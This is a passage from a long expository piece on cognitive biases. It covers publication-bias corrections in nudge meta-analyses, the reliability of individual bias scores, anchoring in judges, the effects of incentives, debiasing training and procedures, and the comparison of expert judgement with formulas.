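Part of the academic average came from faulty data. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), the Data Colada researchers traced the three largest effects in it to one study in a Swedish supermarket. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than others appeared to raise the organic share of banana sales from 25% to 76%, but the study compared sales with the previous week's instead of randomly assigning some shoppers to get no message. Another large effect, reported as 27 points, should have been about 5, because the schools in that study already differed before it began. DellaVigna and Linos then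 checked the largest 37 of their 74 academic effects, found only one more doubtful study, and lowered the academic average from 8.7 to 6.4 points, which is still more than four times the nudge units' figure.

Even with a complete list of trials, researchers can still choose which outcomes or adjustments to report. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found that models that assumed selective reporting fitted the nudge units' results better than models that did not. They called this evidence only suggestive. They also compared 32 of one unit's published plans with its final reports. All but two reports gave the planned main outcome or disclosed the change, but 28 of the plans did not specify a sample size.

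These results also bear on Schimmack's objection. DellaVigna and Linos found that assuming true effects follow a single bell curve was too restrictive and would bias the estimates, and the 2024 reanalysis also found that a single bell curve fitted poorly. Like Schimmack, it found that selection seemed to be mainly against negative results rather than non-significant ones.

The 1.4-point average can't be used to estimate the effect of defaults. DellaVigna and Linos left out the only trial that changed a default, and nudge units could seldom change defaults. The strongest evidence on defaults comes from large samples, where selecting significant results inflates the average very little. The 49-point rise in participation under automatic enrolment is far too large to be an artefact of selection.

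### Corrections that disagree

Two newer syntheses show how much can depend on the method. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 effects from 91 studies that had tried to make people's behaviour greener without paying them. The uncorrected average was a small improvement of 0.093, and small studies reported much larger effects than big ones:

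| People per group | Number of effects | Average improvement, uncorrected (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 82 | 0.335 |
| 100 to 500 | 45 | 0.137 |
| Over 500 | 17 | 0.028 |

Bayesian averaging reduced the overall estimate to zero, with a Bayes factor of 63.5 in favour of no average effect. Nearly all the weight in that average went to a model that extends a straight line to a hypothetical study with no chance error. When Hardaker and colleagues used only selection models, the estimate was 0.064 and the Bayes factor was an inconclusive 0.78.

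The strong verdict therefore depends on treating the pattern in the table as bias. Some of that pattern may reflect real differences between studies, for instance if small studies relied more on volunteers. Studies of volunteers had an average effect of 0.278 before correction, compared with 0.040 for the others. The 11 effects classed as nudges averaged 0.169 after the full correction, but the interval included zero.

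Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) combined 14 meta-analyses of nudges, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, which summarises their results, the average effect size was 0.27. Bayesian averaging across models of publication bias gave 0.29, but a correction for small-study effects gave 0.004. Hu and colleagues warned that such corrections can lower estimates too much, and that their synthesis has the same weaknesses as the meta-analyses in it, only three of which had been registered in advance. Nudges that change how options are arranged, including defaults, had an average effect size of 0.40, which was not reliably different from the 0.23 for nudges that give information.

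*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) is broader still, drawing on 269 meta-analyses of nudges, financial incentives and other ways of changing behaviour. After correction, the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 but stayed above zero (credible interval 0.044 to 0.08). Because this average includes incentives, it isn't an estimate for nudges alone.

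### Anchoring in many laboratories

Anchoring has been replicated in a project that avoided the problem of missing studies. In the first Many Labs project, published in 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the same set of classic experiments in 36 separate samples, totalling more than 6,300 people. They fixed the procedure in advance and reported the results from every sample, whether or not the effect appeared.

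Four of the tasks came from Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring study. People estimated the height of Mount Everest, the population of Chicago, the distance from San Francisco to New York and the number of babies born each day in the United States. The average standardised effects ranged from about 1.2 for the distance to 2.4 for the number of births, all larger than the original estimate of 0.93. This fits the meta-analysis of fifty years of anchoring research, whose average also stayed large after correction.

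These results leave no reasonable doubt that anchoring is real in this kind of task, but they don't show that every anchor has such a large effect. Participants knew that each number was too high or too low, which gave them information about the answer. Evidence about this kind of anchor also doesn't make up for the weak results for incidental anchors, such as the number in a restaurant's name.

### Questions to put to a claimed effect

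- **Has anyone corrected the headline figure for publication bias?** The statistician Beth Tipton, quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog Statistical Modeling, points out that nobody would accept an uncorrected figure as the main result of an observational study that had adjusted for confounding.
- **How large were the studies?** If most could detect only effects about as big as the one they report, the true effect is probably smaller.
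- **Do different corrections agree?** If one gives zero and another gives 0.3, the answer depends on an assumption that the data have not settled.
- **What went into the average?** Reading the few studies with the largest effects is a quick way to find errors and results that don't belong.
- **How much do true effects vary?** A range for the effect in a new setting is more useful for a forecast than a confidence interval for the average.
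- **Is there a complete record of trials, or a large replication that reported every result?** If so, it should usually count for more than a corrected average of published studies, provided it tested the same kind of effect.

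## Judging whether a bias holds across people, experts and high stakes

Comparing two groups of property valuers can show that asking prices sway valuers on average, but not which valuers they sway most. To find that out, an investigator needs a score for each person, and the scores have to rank people in much the same order if everyone takes the test again.

Reliability is the extent to which differences in score reflect lasting differences between people rather than chance. One can think of it as the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test. Researchers usually want it to be at least 0.7.

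Suppose two valuers picked at random take both versions, and one looks more biased on the first. If scores follow a bell curve, the same valuer will look more biased on the second 75% of the time when the reliability is 0.7 and 66% of the time when it is 0.48, compared with 50% by chance.

*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, a review by Vincent Berthet that includes new experiments, cites a reliability of 0.48 for the combined score on 15 classic tasks. Another set of 13 tasks had a reliability of 0.37 in one version and 0.23 in the other. Both sets used only one question per task, so chance had a large effect on the scores.

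### Why a strong effect can give a poor test

Suppose an anchor raises people's estimates by 20 points on average. Some people really are more susceptible than others, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 points to each person's score. Reliability is the share of the variance (the standard deviation squared) that comes from real differences:

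5² ÷ (5² + 10²) = 25 ÷ 125 = 0.2

With 200 people, the average effect would still be accurate to within about 1.6 points, so it would be clear that the anchor worked. Averaging across people largely cancels out the chance errors that remain in each person's score. An effect that is similar in everyone is easy to detect but leaves few real differences between people for a test to measure. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox.

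Berthet's questions about sunk costs, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already spent on it, are an extreme case. The average score was far above the answer scored as unbiased (*d* = 2.99), but the reliability was 0.08. The large *d* is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the scale ran from 1 (unbiased) to 6 and the average of 3.61 was close to the 3.5 expected from random answers.

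Better questions can make a measure of bias more reliable. Berthet first measured framing, the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or losses, by giving students both versions of four problems. The reliability was only 0.15, perhaps because students noticed the repetition and tried to be consistent. It was 0.74 in a later test that used eight pairs of problems with different stories but the same numbers, such as a runaway car and a derailing train that each threatened 120 lives.

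Anchoring has proved harder. Röseler and colleagues collected 41 studies with 9,825 people and calculated how well susceptibility on one question predicted susceptibility on another. The correlation averaged about 0.13. For a test of *k* questions with an average correlation of *r*, the reliability is:

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A six-question test, the typical length in these studies, would therefore have a reliability of about 0.47, and reaching 0.7 would take 16 questions.

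A few studies had much higher reliability, but mostly because they confused anchoring with a habit of guessing high. If every anchor is high, someone with that habit will look strongly anchored on every question, so each person needs to see both high and low anchors.

Berthet reached 0.68 with a different procedure. People made an estimate, saw an anchor, and then estimated again. Someone who moved from 1,000 to 1,100 after seeing an anchor of 1,500 had moved 100 of the 500 points towards it and scored 0.2. Röseler and colleagues left such studies out because a person's first estimate acts as a second anchor. In their view, the score measures how far someone prefers outside advice to their own opinion. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß found that reliability differs considerably between anchoring and advice-taking, although both draw estimates towards an outside number.

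Unreliable scores also make it hard to learn what kind of person is easily anchored. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler argue that this unreliability is probably one reason researchers have found too little evidence to link anchoring with personality.

### Are some people more biased in general?

Berthet tested 157 students on eight biases and found no correlation above 0.22 between any two. If some people were simply more biased than others, the correlations should be stronger, because a person who scored high on one bias would tend to score high on the rest.

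Unreliable tests could partly explain this, because chance errors weaken correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Anchoring had a correlation of 0.22 with hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had expected it. The tests had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.45, and unreliable tests lower the observed correlation, so the true correlation could be about 0.4.

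In a second experiment, Berthet gave 104 people improved tests of framing, overconfidence and outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out. The correlations between the three tests were only 0.06, 0.08 and −0.10. Unreliable measurement is a less likely explanation here, because all three tests had reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.85. A sample of that size could miss a weak general tendency towards bias but probably not a strong one.

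Earlier studies also found that it took at least two factors to describe people's scores, and that performance on bias tasks was only moderately related to cognitive ability. An employer therefore can't assume that staff who do well on a general bias test will resist anchors. The test has to include many questions that measure the particular error that matters in the job.

### Do experts make the same errors?

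An irrelevant number can influence professionals even in judgements they make for a living. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews several experiments that tested this with lawyers. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told that the number was random. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

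Some participants may not have believed that the number was random, so in the next experiment junior lawyers rolled dice themselves and wrote down the result as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give either three or nine. Although 79% said that the demand was not relevant to their decision, those who rolled nine gave longer sentences. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack reported both experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006).

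The dice result comes from lawyers early in their careers, but experience did not seem to help in related experiments. Prosecutors' demands influenced experienced judges as much as junior lawyers, and the judges felt much more certain of their sentences. In another study, a courtroom heckler also affected sentences by shouting for five years in jail or for the defendant's release.

*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, reports similar results from much larger groups, totalling more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Among other effects, judges gave shorter sentences when they had to express them in months instead of years.

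All these cases were hypothetical. Court records show that real sentences also follow prosecutors' requests closely, but this is weaker evidence of bias, because prosecutors ask for more when a crime is more serious.

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, both lawyers and laypeople. The average effect was *d* = 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without one. A larger effect is to be expected without a control group, because comparing high anchors with low ones combines the effects of both. The researchers found signs of publication bias, so both figures may be too high. They also found preliminary evidence that the effect depends on legal expertise and on how relevant the anchor is to the case. According to Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*,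 which quotes their discussion, the effect was somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones.

Expertise might reduce anchoring more when it includes knowing the answer. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found less anchoring among people who felt they knew more about a subject. Someone who knows the height of Mount Everest doesn't need to estimate it, but a judge with 13 years' experience still has to choose a shoplifter's sentence without a correct answer to look up.

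### Confirmation bias in national risk analysts

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reported results more favourable to experts. The researchers tested 71 people who had helped to assess the risks facing a European country, such as floods and terrorism, and compared them with 118 master's students on risk-related courses. The 56 analysts who completed both rounds of tests made up more than half of all such analysts in the country.

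Participants chose which cards to turn over to check a rule, as in Wason's selection task. They also chose how to test what had caused something. Only some of the questions were about national risks. Scores ran from 0, for no biased answers, to 1.

Both groups showed confirmation bias, but the analysts showed less, both on questions about risk and on general questions. The researchers had expected a difference only on the risk questions, because earlier studies suggested that expertise seldom carries over to other subjects.

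This gap doesn't show that working as an analyst reduces bias. The government had selected the analysts, who were about 20 years older than the students on average and had more education. Nearly half already knew something about cognitive biases, compared with a tenth of the students. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but such adjustments are unreliable when two groups overlap so little in age. People who reason well may also be more likely to become risk analysts.

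Everyone had about 40 minutes of training between the two rounds of tests. This was a short lecture on biases and a group exercise based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in both groups but did not disappear in either.

The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the questions. Half the participants took the two sets of questions in the opposite order, so the improvement can't be explained by the second set being easier. The second test followed soon after the training, so we don't know from this study whether the benefit lasted.

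The scores are better suited to comparing groups than to ranking individual analysts. In a pilot study, the two sets of risk questions had reliabilities of 0.67 and 0.52, and scores on the general and risk questions correlated at only 0.19. Asking analysts how biased they are would not help either. On average, both groups thought they were less biased than other people, and people's ratings of their own bias were unrelated to their confirmation bias scores.

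### Do people do better when more is at stake?

Economists have long suspected that people make these errors because laboratory studies give them little reason to think hard. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, a normal amount for an experiment, and others could earn about $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income.

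For the anchoring questions, the last digit of each student's phone number determined whether the anchor was about 20 or about 80. Students then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Each extra point on the anchor raised estimates by 0.49 points at standard pay and 0.51 at very high pay. The data are compatible with very high pay changing this effect by anything from a fall of about 0.14 to a rise of 0.17, so it may have reduced anchoring modestly, but it clearly did not remove it.

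Other students answered different kinds of question:

| Task | Correct at standard pay | Change at very high pay |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +10 points |
| Bayes's rule, using percentages | 11% | −3 points |
| Bayes's rule, using numbers of people or cases | 25% | +8 points |
| Selection task with numbers and colours | 19% | −5 points |
| Selection task about under-age drinking | 59% | +3 points |

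Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. In one of these questions, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is 10 shillings, but the right answer is 5. People can catch this mistake by checking their answer, but more effort helps little if they don't know how to approach a problem.

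Students tried harder for the larger bonus, taking about 40% longer on average. But across all the tasks, each extra minute was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of a correct answer. A group of 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics had expected a larger improvement, predicting that performance would rise by about a quarter between standard and very high pay.

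Enke and colleagues assigned the two bonuses at random, so their experiment is better evidence about the effect of pay than the link that *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports between incentives and weaker anchoring. Their result also agrees with the metastudy's direct test of incentives.

Enke and colleagues also consider their result a direct test of Lieder and Griffiths's resource-rational theory, which predicts less anchoring when the stakes are higher, and they conclude that the theory failed. A defender of the theory could point out that the larger bonus led students to spend only 24 seconds longer on each anchoring question, so they may have thought that more effort would achieve little.

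Their experiment also leaves out much of what may protect people from bias in high-stakes decisions outside the laboratory. The students worked alone for a few minutes, without advice, feedback or a chance to learn from mistakes. Studies of game shows and real markets generally find biases under high stakes too, but they don't compare the same decision at different stakes.

### Do biases do any harm?

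Someone can break a rule of logic in an experiment without ever being worse off for it. Gigerenzer argues there is little evidence that biases reduce people's health, wealth or happiness. He relies on a 2016 review by Hal Arkes and colleagues, who searched for evidence of such harm in studies of inconsistent choices.

A person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A is inconsistent. In theory, a trader could charge them a small fee for each swap until their money ran out. The review covered more than 100 studies of this inconsistency and found none in which anyone had become such a "money pump". It also covered more than 1,000 studies of people who reversed their preferences when the question changed. The reversals and their costs largely disappeared when people received financial feedback or when others could trade on their inconsistency.

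Gigerenzer acknowledges that a lack of evidence that biases cause harm does not show that they are harmless. Few laboratory studies track how participants fare outside the laboratory. Unreliable tests also make harm harder to detect. If a bias truly correlated at 0.3 with money problems, a test of the bias with a reliability of 0.48 would show a correlation of only about 0.2, even if the researchers measured the money problems perfectly. If a bias harmed everyone equally, comparing more biased people with less biased ones would not reveal the harm.

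Some evidence does link bias to bad outcomes in people's lives. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues developed a set of seven decision-making tasks, including ones that measure resistance to framing and to sunk costs. According to Berthet's review, people who did worse on the tasks reported more of the bad experiences that poor decisions can cause. This is a correlation, and some of the tasks measure general skills, such as applying a rule correctly, so it doesn't show that any one bias caused those experiences.

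Researchers can measure the cost of defaults in money. For example, staff who stayed at the British firm's 12% default missed out on matching contributions.

A biased judgement may also harm someone other than the person who makes it. When an irrelevant number leads a judge to add months to a sentence, the defendant serves the extra time, and the judge's own health and finances don't suffer. Studies that look only for harm to the biased person would miss this. Heerma van Voss and colleagues give a much larger example, the American intelligence analysts who concluded too early that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Reviewers later blamed confirmation bias, and analysts who had been involved agreed. But both groups were explaining a failure they already knew about, and nobody can rerun the events with unbiased analysts to see whether the United States would still have gone to war.

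## Reducing the errors while a person still decides

There are two ways to make a person's judgements less biased: training the person beforehand and changing the procedure, meaning the steps they follow and what they see at each step. Training could help with decisions nobody foresaw, whereas a procedure helps only where somebody has put it in place. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. Most tested a way to change either how people think or how the decision is presented to them, and none compared the two directly.

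### What training achieves on average

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of teaching students to avoid biases, with 383 effects and 10,941 participants. The average benefit, from 160 effects in 41 of the trials, was *g* = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained students.

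Even this small average may be too high. The researchers rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result. They also found some risk of publication bias, and even slight inflation would matter with an average this small.

Overconfidence was relatively easy to reduce, perhaps because feedback shows people how often they are wrong. Judging by resemblance was hard to change, and in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* two of the researchers write that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge". Games worked better than lectures, though the trials of each may differ in other ways too. According to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), students gained most from hands-on practice with quick feedback, and from training that covered several biases.

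The gains were on the tasks that the training targeted. Whether they reach new tasks, or decisions outside the classroom, remains an open question.

### A whole semester of practice

Longer training may do more. Bishop, Feltz and Conway, in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied a university class that taught five rules:

- Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean).
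- Ignore sunk costs.
- Consider what else the time or money could achieve (opportunity costs).
- Don't expect chance events to even out (the gambler's fallacy is to expect this).

The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort they have already put into it. Once students had agreed to the rule, they applied it to harder cases for the rest of the semester. When they failed to follow it, the teacher reminded them that they had agreed to it.

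The researchers gave the students some facts and a conclusion, and asked how strongly the facts supported the conclusion, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very strongly). In one item, crime in Moldova fell by 3% in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had worked. Lower scores are better because the facts give the conclusions little or no support.

The 113 students in the class improved much more than 284 students in other philosophy classes on every rule except the gambler's fallacy, with effects from *d* = 0.91 to 2.01. Sixteen months later, 94 of the 397 answered a new set of questions. Their average scores were:

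| Rule | Trained: before, after, 16 months later | Others: before, after, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 4.54, 2.32, 3.39 | 4.32, 4.26, 4.98 |
| Regression to the mean | 4.75, 2.04, 3.18 | 4.75, 4.86, 4.25 |
| Sunk costs | 4.79, 1.54, 1.86 | 5.59, 5.38, 4.17 |
| Opportunity costs | 5.50, 2.39, 2.32 | 5.29, 5.45, 4.95 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 1.96, 1.93, 1.86 | 2.18, 2.35, 2.52 |

Bishop and his co-authors report effects of 0.83 to 1.06 for the first four rules in this smaller group, but those figures combine all three surveys, including the one at the end of the class. Comparing only the scores at 16 months gives a *d* of about 1.5 for opportunity costs, 1.3 for sunk costs, 1.0 for correlation and 0.6 for regression to the mean. The benefit lasted, but it varied more between rules than in the combined figures. The gambler's fallacy question was probably too easy, since students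 scored about 2 before the class and had little room to improve.

The students chose their own classes, so although both groups started with similar scores, the trained students may have been keener to learn this kind of reasoning. Assigning students to classes at random would have ruled that out. One of the researchers taught the class and helped to run the surveys. The surveys all used the same format, with a single question per rule, so a student could have learned to recognise that format without reasoning differently elsewhere. The class did not target anchoring, confirmation bias, recency or defaults, so its large effects are weak evidence about whether a semester of practice would reduce those errors.

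### Earlier experiments with games and videos

Much of the optimism about training goes back to Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*. They randomly assigned people either to play a computer game for about an hour or to watch a 30-minute video. Both explained certain biases and how to avoid them, but only the game gave players practice and personal feedback. One experiment covered confirmation bias and another covered anchoring, each along with two other biases. The table shows how far bias fell from its level before training, as *d*:

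| | Game, at once | Game, later | Video, at once | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias (later = 8 weeks) | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring (later = 12 weeks) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

People were assigned to the game or the video at random, so the game's larger reduction in confirmation bias is good evidence that practice or feedback helped. How much each one reduced bias is less certain, because neither experiment had an untrained group and people may improve just by taking the test again. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later study in which people who had watched an unrelated video were also less biased eight weeks afterwards, though they improved less than people who had played the games.

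The same problem affects a result that Morewedge and his co-authors considered especially important. Eight weeks after playing the game, people had improved both on the kinds of confirmation bias it covered (*d* = 0.24) and on kinds it did not (*d* = 0.65). They may have applied what they learned to the new kinds, or they may have become used to the tests.

Korteling and his co-authors dismissed all the anchoring results because answers to the anchoring questions were too inconsistent with one another. That goes too far, because an unreliable test can still detect a change in a group's average. But they also cite a study in which a game and a slideshow reduced anchoring when used together but not when used separately.

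Their review looked for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training, or in a realistic setting without telling people it was a test. Only 12 studies qualified, and only one of those met the second condition.

That study was *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019). At a French business school, 290 graduate students worked on a case in which they led a motor-racing team and decided whether to race or withdraw. The story and the prize money favoured racing, but two charts, read together, showed that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold. Some students had already played the confirmation bias game, on average 18 days earlier, and nobody had told them that the case was connected with it.

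Trained students chose to race less often than untrained students (58.8% compared with 72.2%). Sellier and her co-authors call this a 29% reduction, but from these figures the drop works out to 19% (13.4 ÷ 72.2). Trained students also wrote fewer arguments for racing, though not clearly more arguments against it.

Whether students trained before or after the case depended on the date they signed up for, so keener or more careful students could have trained first. To check this, the researchers looked only at the 50 students who played the game within a day of the case, before or after it. Of these, 50% of the trained students chose to race, against 86% of the others. A difference between early and late volunteers is therefore a less likely explanation, but the sample is small. Korteling and colleagues also suspect that the game taught a narrow trick, looking for evidence against a stated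 hypothesis, which would not help people who interpret or remember evidence one-sidedly. The study of national risk analysts doesn't resolve these doubts because it had no untrained group.

### One change of procedure for each error

**To limit anchoring, people should record an estimate before they see anyone else's number.** Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier experiments with 657 people in total and found no evidence that a warning changed anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* showed that putting the anchor on a separate page doesn't help much either.

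The evidence for collecting estimates before anyone names a number is indirect. OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of a journal on decisions in organisations, summarises five preregistered studies by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, with 6,981 people. Some people asked for advice with an open question, such as how long a project would take. Others included their own number, for example by asking whether eight weeks would be enough. Including a number made the final decision less accurate, but it also made a better impression on the adviser, which may be why people do it. Collecting estimates first avoids this problem, though people may then stick to their own first figure.

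One way to counter **confirmation bias** is to list reasons why the favoured answer could be wrong, which psychologists call "consider the opposite". The best evidence for it concerns anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts were less influenced by an anchor after listing arguments against it. In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues tested a quick online version with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. Participants saw a number that could act as an anchor, then rated a member of staff or set a deadline for answering citizens' emails. Asking them for two reasons why the number was inappropriate reduced its influence, though how well this worked seemed to depend on the situation.

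Nagtegaal and colleagues chose the technique because they thought anchors make people recall facts that fit the anchor. Later experiments undermined that theory, though the technique may work for another reason. They also cite older studies in which it reduced confirmation bias, but training against that bias has had poor results, so the technique is worth testing before relying on it.

**Varying the order of the evidence, or judging only at the end, can reduce recency bias.** A random order turns the bias into noise because the effect no longer always favours the same side, though each judge is still as sensitive to order. Averaging the judgements of two people who saw opposite orders removes more of the effect. In the infection study, pairs of physicians who saw opposite orders would average about 55%, instead of 59% or 51% depending on the order.

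Presenting information in a fixed order makes judges agree more, but any order effect then pushes them all the same way. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* suggests using a standard sequence of checks to limit order effects, but does not test this. Nurses may have medical reasons to check breathing first, but a hiring panel has no such reason to read references last.

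Some direct evidence supports waiting until the end to judge. Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors showed recency only when they judged item by item. Waiting also lets people compare options side by side. Fasolo and colleagues describe an experiment in which recruiters who assessed several candidates together paid more attention to individual performance, and showed less gender bias, than those who assessed them one at a time.

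**Requiring an active choice is better than setting a default unless there is good reason to favour one option.** In the retirement plan described earlier, more new staff joined when they had to choose than under opt-in, though choosing takes effort. A default is easier to justify when someone has established which option is best and expects it to stay best. In one study that Fasolo and colleagues describe, entering people for a competitive pay scheme unless they opted out narrowed the gender gap in participation.

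### A hiring panel that uses all four

Suppose a company's hiring panels have four members, who score each candidate out of 100 and decide whom to interview. At present they see a recruiter's score first, read the work sample and then the references, discuss each as they go, and use a form with "reject" already ticked. Under the new procedure:

1. Each member reads a short summary of the application and writes down a score before seeing the recruiter's score or hearing a colleague's.
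2. Each member writes two reasons why that score could be wrong, and looks for evidence on both.
3. Two members read the work sample first and two read the references first. Nobody gives a final score until they have read everything.
4. The form has boxes for "interview" and "reject", with neither ticked, and members must tick one.

To find out whether bias falls, the company randomly assigns panels to the old or the new procedure and gives them all the same invented candidates. It should not plant false scores in real applications, because that could cost someone a job. Partway through each file, members record a score, see a test result of known reliability, and score the candidate again. The results might be:

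| Error | What varies at random | What to calculate | Old | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Recruiter's score of 40 or 80 | Gap between median final scores ÷ 40 | (66 − 50) ÷ 40 = 0.4 | (60 − 56) ÷ 40 = 0.1 |
| Confirmation bias | Good or bad test result | Average change in score when the result agrees with the member's view, minus average change when it disagrees | 9 − 4 = 5 | 7 − 7 = 0 |
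| Recency | Which document comes last | Average score with the more favourable document last, minus average with it first | 62 − 54 = 8 | 59 − 57 = 2 |
| Default | Box ticked in advance (old procedure only) | Share interviewed with "interview" ticked, minus share with "reject" ticked | 55% − 35% = 20 points | No default |

The last row can't show an improvement, because a form without a default has no default effect to measure. The company should instead record the share interviewed under active choice. If that share is 50%, the ticked "reject" box had been lowering it by 15 points.

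Members of a panel influence one another, so the company needs many panels, not just many members. It should also keep members' first scores, so that it can check whether their scores drift back towards the recruiter's number during discussion.

### When a correction goes too far

People can overcorrect for a bias. A panel member who has learned to distrust the recruiter's score may ignore it even when the recruiter knows something useful, and someone who always looks for objections may reject good candidates.

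Overcorrection for anchoring can be detected by comparison with a group that never sees the recruiter's score. Suppose that group's median is 58, and the median among members who see a recruiter's score of 80 is 66 under the old procedure and 60 under the new one. The new procedure has then reduced anchoring. A median of 54 would instead suggest that members were overcorrecting by moving their scores away from the recruiter's. For recency, overcorrection would appear as a negative gap, which is a primacy effect.

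The company should also include some candidates for whom the obvious first impression is right. If panels using the new procedure misjudge these candidates more often, the procedure is making people doubt sound judgements as well as poor ones.

Bishop and colleagues included a check of this kind in their survey, using two items whose facts did support the conclusion. Trained students' ratings of these items fell by about 0.2 points by the end of the class, compared with 1.6 to 4.0 points for items on the four rules they had learned. General scepticism therefore explains little of the improvement. At 16 months, however, the trained students rated one of the sound arguments at 5.57, against 6.27 among the other students, so some may have become slightly too critical.

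The racing case had no such check. Withdrawing was both the better and the more cautious choice, so training that only made students more cautious would have looked like a success. Sellier and her co-authors tried to rule this out by adjusting for students' confidence in their decisions. The effect of training remained but was only just statistically significant, and confidence in a decision is different from willingness to take a risk. In *Rewiring decision-making* (2024), they argue that the students' better choices reduce the concern about overcorrection. A second case, in which staying in the race was the right decision, would have tested for overcorrection directly.

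## Comparing an expert with a formula

Even with training and better procedures, a person still makes the decision, and some anchoring or recency effects may remain. The alternative is a mechanical rule, a fixed formula or algorithm that always gives the same output for the same inputs. Suppose a company ranks job applicants by adding up their marks for a work sample, a test and an interview. The total doesn't depend on a number someone mentioned beforehand, on which document came last in the file or on which box was already ticked. The formula also can't give extra weight to evidence that supports an early favourite.

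A formula can still inherit bias from its inputs or from its target, the outcome people built it to predict. If the interviewers saw a recruiter's score before giving their own marks, the anchor has affected one of the three numbers. If the company chose the formula's weights to predict supervisors' ratings, the formula will favour the kind of employee supervisors favour, whether or not those employees do the job well.

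### What removing noise is worth

Bias and noise each add their square to the average squared error, which is why a biased but steady rule can beat an unbiased, erratic one. Forecasts have a third source of error, because similar cases turn out differently for reasons nobody could have known:

average squared error = bias² + noise² + unpredictable variation

Suppose valuers forecast what houses will sell for. Their forecasts are $6,000 too high on average, and different valuers' forecasts for the same house have a standard deviation of $8,000. Sale prices also vary around the best possible forecast, with a standard deviation of $10,000. In thousands of dollars, squared:

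| Forecaster | Bias² | Noise² | Unpredictable variation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuers | 36 | 64 | 100 | 200 |
| Valuers after training that removes all bias | 0 | 64 | 100 | 164 |
| Formula with the valuers' bias | 36 | 0 | 100 | 136 |
| Formula that is $9,000 too high | 81 | 0 | 100 | 181 |

The formula in the third row uses only knowledge the valuers already have and is just as biased as they are, but it is more accurate because it is consistent. It beats even valuers with no bias. A formula would have to be off by more than $10,000 on average before the untrained valuers did better.

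This calculation assumes that the scatter in the valuers' forecasts is unrelated to the price. If some of the scatter reflects things that one valuer noticed and the formula leaves out, such as damp in the cellar, removing it also removes useful information, and only a test can show how much.

### Meehl's question and a fair test

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical formulas better predict outcomes such as whether a student will do well or a prisoner will reoffend. He separated the information used in a prediction from the way it is combined, and his question was only about the combining, since even an interviewer's impression can go into a formula as a rating.

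In a fair test, the expert and the formula get the same cases and the same information, and neither influences the outcome they are predicting. Experts sometimes make their own predictions come true. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, serves it less attentively and gets a small tip. The formula must also be tested on new cases, because weights chosen to fit past cases partly fit chance patterns in them.

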